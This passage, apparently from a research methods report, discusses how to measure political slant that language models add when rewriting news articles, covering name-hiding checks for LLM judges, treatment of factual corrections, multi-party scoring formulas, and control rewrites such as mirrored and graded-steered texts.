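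Not all of this is error, because a party's name is evidence about what a vague promise means. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But this effect makes edits harder to measure, because a model that shortens "the Republican senator" to "the senator" may change the judge's score for the whole article.

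Judges can also react to information about the writer. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and it fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. That model's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence dropped from 85% when the source was "a person" to 0% when it was "a person from China". The study measured agreement rather than slant, but its result is a good reason not to tell a judge who wrote a text or which version is the rewrite.

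*How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, 2026) tested the effect of hiding names by replacing the target of a political sentence with a pronoun or a vague description. A Qwen model then gave about 25% of the sentences a different political label, but only 4% changed between "biased" and "not biased". The 4% figure is weak evidence that the model's bias judgments are stable, because its published precision and recall imply that it called about 92% of the original sentences biased, which left little room for change.

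The 25% isn't an error rate either, because a different label could be correct once a name is replaced. For example, one sentence called Black Lives Matter a religious cult. With "they" in place of the name, a reader couldn't tell whether the sentence leaned left or right.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, found that hiding countries' names hardly changed a judge's scores. They asked models to analyse imaginary war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the offending country and the victim. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers. Its scores with the names hidden agreed with the original scores almost as well as a simple repeat did (0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). Names probably matter less in this task than in scoring political slant because a judge can compare "invasion" in one answer with "security operation" in the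 other without the countries' names, but it can't place a sentence on the left or right without the name of whoever the sentence attacks.

Researchers should score each pair twice, once as written and once with the same names hidden in both texts. If the two estimates of added slant differ, the names are affecting the scores, and researchers have to read examples to find out whether the judge was relying on a stereotype or on information it needed.

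### Is correcting a false claim slant?

Suppose the reporter's paragraph had also said that the estate tax applies to every inheritance. That is false, because smaller estates are exempt. A model that removed the sentence would make the paragraph more accurate, but most measures would record a move to the left because the sentence was an argument for repeal.

Correcting or deleting false claims may count as slant if the model checks one side's claims more closely than the other's, even when each correction is right. Deleting a false claim can also remove news. If a senator makes the claim in a speech, deleting it hides what the senator said, and a reporter would normally keep the quotation and add the correction. The model could also be wrong about the facts.

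The argument against penalising corrections is that doing so rewards a model for repeating falsehoods. One political side may make more false claims about a topic than the other, so an editor who applied the same standard to both could still move a batch of articles in one direction.

Training a model to be truthful may also have political effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score possible answers and are used to train chatbots, on several collections of true and false statements. The reward models tended to lean left. This could be because the collections were politically lopsided or because true statements share some features with left-leaning ones. Either way, a model trained to prefer true statements might also prefer left-leaning ones when accuracy isn't at issue.

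A separate comparison of the facts in the source and the rewrite can settle part of the dispute. The researcher lists the factual claims in each source text and records whether the rewrite keeps, changes or drops them. People who know the subject then mark each claim as true, false or disputed, and note which side it helps. They should do this without seeing the rewrite.

Suppose the articles contain 60 false claims that help Republicans and 40 that help Democrats. If the model drops 30 of those that help Republicans and 20 of those that help Democrats, it has removed half of each side's false claims, and the score moves left because the articles had more false claims that help Republicans. If it drops 45 and 10, it has applied a stricter standard to the claims that help Republicans. The true claims need the same comparison, because a model that drops more of one side's true claims adds slant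 however it treats the false ones.

The researcher can also separate the effect of factual corrections from the rest of the added slant. An editor removes from the source text only the false claims that the model removed, and the researcher scores this version too. If the source scores 0.70, the corrected source 0.64 and the rewrite 0.55, the corrections account for −0.06 of the added slant and everything else for −0.09.

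This doesn't settle whether a model should correct facts when the user asked only for better prose. It also doesn't help with claims that experts dispute, or with a sentence such as "The tax forces some heirs to sell land", which can be true and still mislead readers about how often that happens.

### One axis, many issues and parties

A single left-right score can hide real changes because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A model that moves articles on immigration to the left and articles on Israel to the right, as the browsers in Xia and colleagues' study did, could have an average shift near zero. Researchers should estimate the shift for each issue before averaging.

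Measures meant to capture the same thing can also move in opposite directions. Earlier research scored American cable channels by their guests' campaign donations and found that Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election. Dutta and colleagues scored the words spoken on air and found that only Fox moved right, while CNN and MSNBC moved sharply left. Both findings could be correct, because a channel can invite more conservative guests and also criticise them more.

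Slant also takes different forms on different issues. Between 2017 and 2025, MSNBC's coverage of elections and immigration mostly criticised Republicans, while its coverage of climate change mostly supported Democratic views. Cutting only the criticism would therefore change the immigration coverage more than the climate coverage.

With more than two parties, a researcher needs a way to combine them. Casarin and colleagues compared the outlets' texts with texts by politicians from each party, and took the parties' positions from a survey of political scientists, who place each party between 0 (extreme left) and 10 (extreme right). In its simplest form, such a score is a weighted average:

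score = Σ w_p × position of party p

where w_p is the share of the text's resemblance that belongs to party p, and the shares add up to one.

If three parties are at 2, 5 and 8, a source text with shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 5. If a model rewrites it in the centre party's language, the shares might become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Because the score is an average, it would still be 5, even though the centre party's share had doubled.

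Reporting the change in each share avoids this. The partisanship formula of Gentzkow and colleagues extends easily to several parties. After hearing phrase j, an observer who starts with equal odds on every party gives party p the probability

(party p's use of j) / (sum of all the parties' use of j)

where use means the phrase's share of a party's speech. Averaging these probabilities over the phrases in a text gives one number for each party, and the changes from source to rewrite add up to zero. In the Netherlands or Germany, "0.05 from the Greens to the Liberals" would be more informative than a small move to the right. The drawback is that each party needs enough speech of its own for a reliable estimate, and small parties may not have it.

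### Control rewrites

Most of these problems would show up in control rewrites, for which the researcher knows roughly what the score should do.

| Control | Result if the measure is sound | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling corrections only | No average shift | The measure reacts to errors or polish |
| Copy-edits by people told to keep the meaning | Average shift near zero, slope near 1 | The measure reacts to editing in general |
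| The model's rewrites of non-political texts | No average shift | The measure reacts to machine style |
| Rewrites steered left and right in graded doses | Shifts in the right direction that grow with the dose, equally on both sides | The measure misses small changes or favours one side |
| Mirrored texts with the parties exchanged | Scores equally far from the centre, on opposite sides | The measure's centre is in the wrong place |

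People or a simple spelling program should make the grammar corrections, rather than a language model. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, a model asked only to fix grammar reversed a student's premise. If the score shifts after a model's edit, the cause could be a real change in meaning, so we couldn't use the shift to judge the measure.

The human copy editors have politics too, so half should be Democrats and half Republicans. The control set also has to be large. With the variance of 0.10 from the earlier example, 50 copy-edits would give a margin of error of about 0.09, which is too wide to rule out a false shift of 0.03.

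The simplest way to steer a rewrite is with a prompt, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, but while "strongly liberal" is further left than "liberal", nobody knows by how much. Editing by hand gives better control. An editor could make one, two, four or eight partisan changes to each article, such as swapping a phrase, softening a claim or cutting an expert, and then make the opposite changes to another copy. The smallest number of changes that moves the score shows how sensitive the measure is. A judge with only three labels might give the same label through the first four changes and then shift a whole category.

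Mirrored texts need the most care. Changing "Republican" to "Democrat" throughout an article that attacks Republicans should reverse a judge's score but leave a phrase count almost unchanged. A true mirror image also swaps the partisan phrases, the experts and the arguments.

Once the measure has passed, the mirrored texts can be used to test the model. In the earlier example, rewriting moved articles at +0.4 by −0.15 and those at −0.4 by +0.09. If two such articles are mirror images, half the sum of their changes, −0.03, is the directional shift. Half the difference shows that the model pulled the texts towards the centre by 0.12 on average. With an even-handed model, the two changes would sum to zero.

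Two rewrites can differ for reasons unrelated to politics, and *Poli-Bias* includes checks for this. Changing only the opening sentence of a prompt produced quite different answers. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension added a further 1.24 points on a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, and swapping fictional or uncontested countries added 0.57. A study of rewriting could include articles about invented parties and use any difference between their mirrored versions as the baseline.

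A mirrored article may also be false. If the real bill came from Republicans, a model might correct a version that attributes it to Democrats, and that correction would look like slant. Abboud and colleagues set their scenarios in the future to reduce this problem, but one Qwen model still rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the main pairs. Invented senators and an invented bill would give the model fewer facts to correct.
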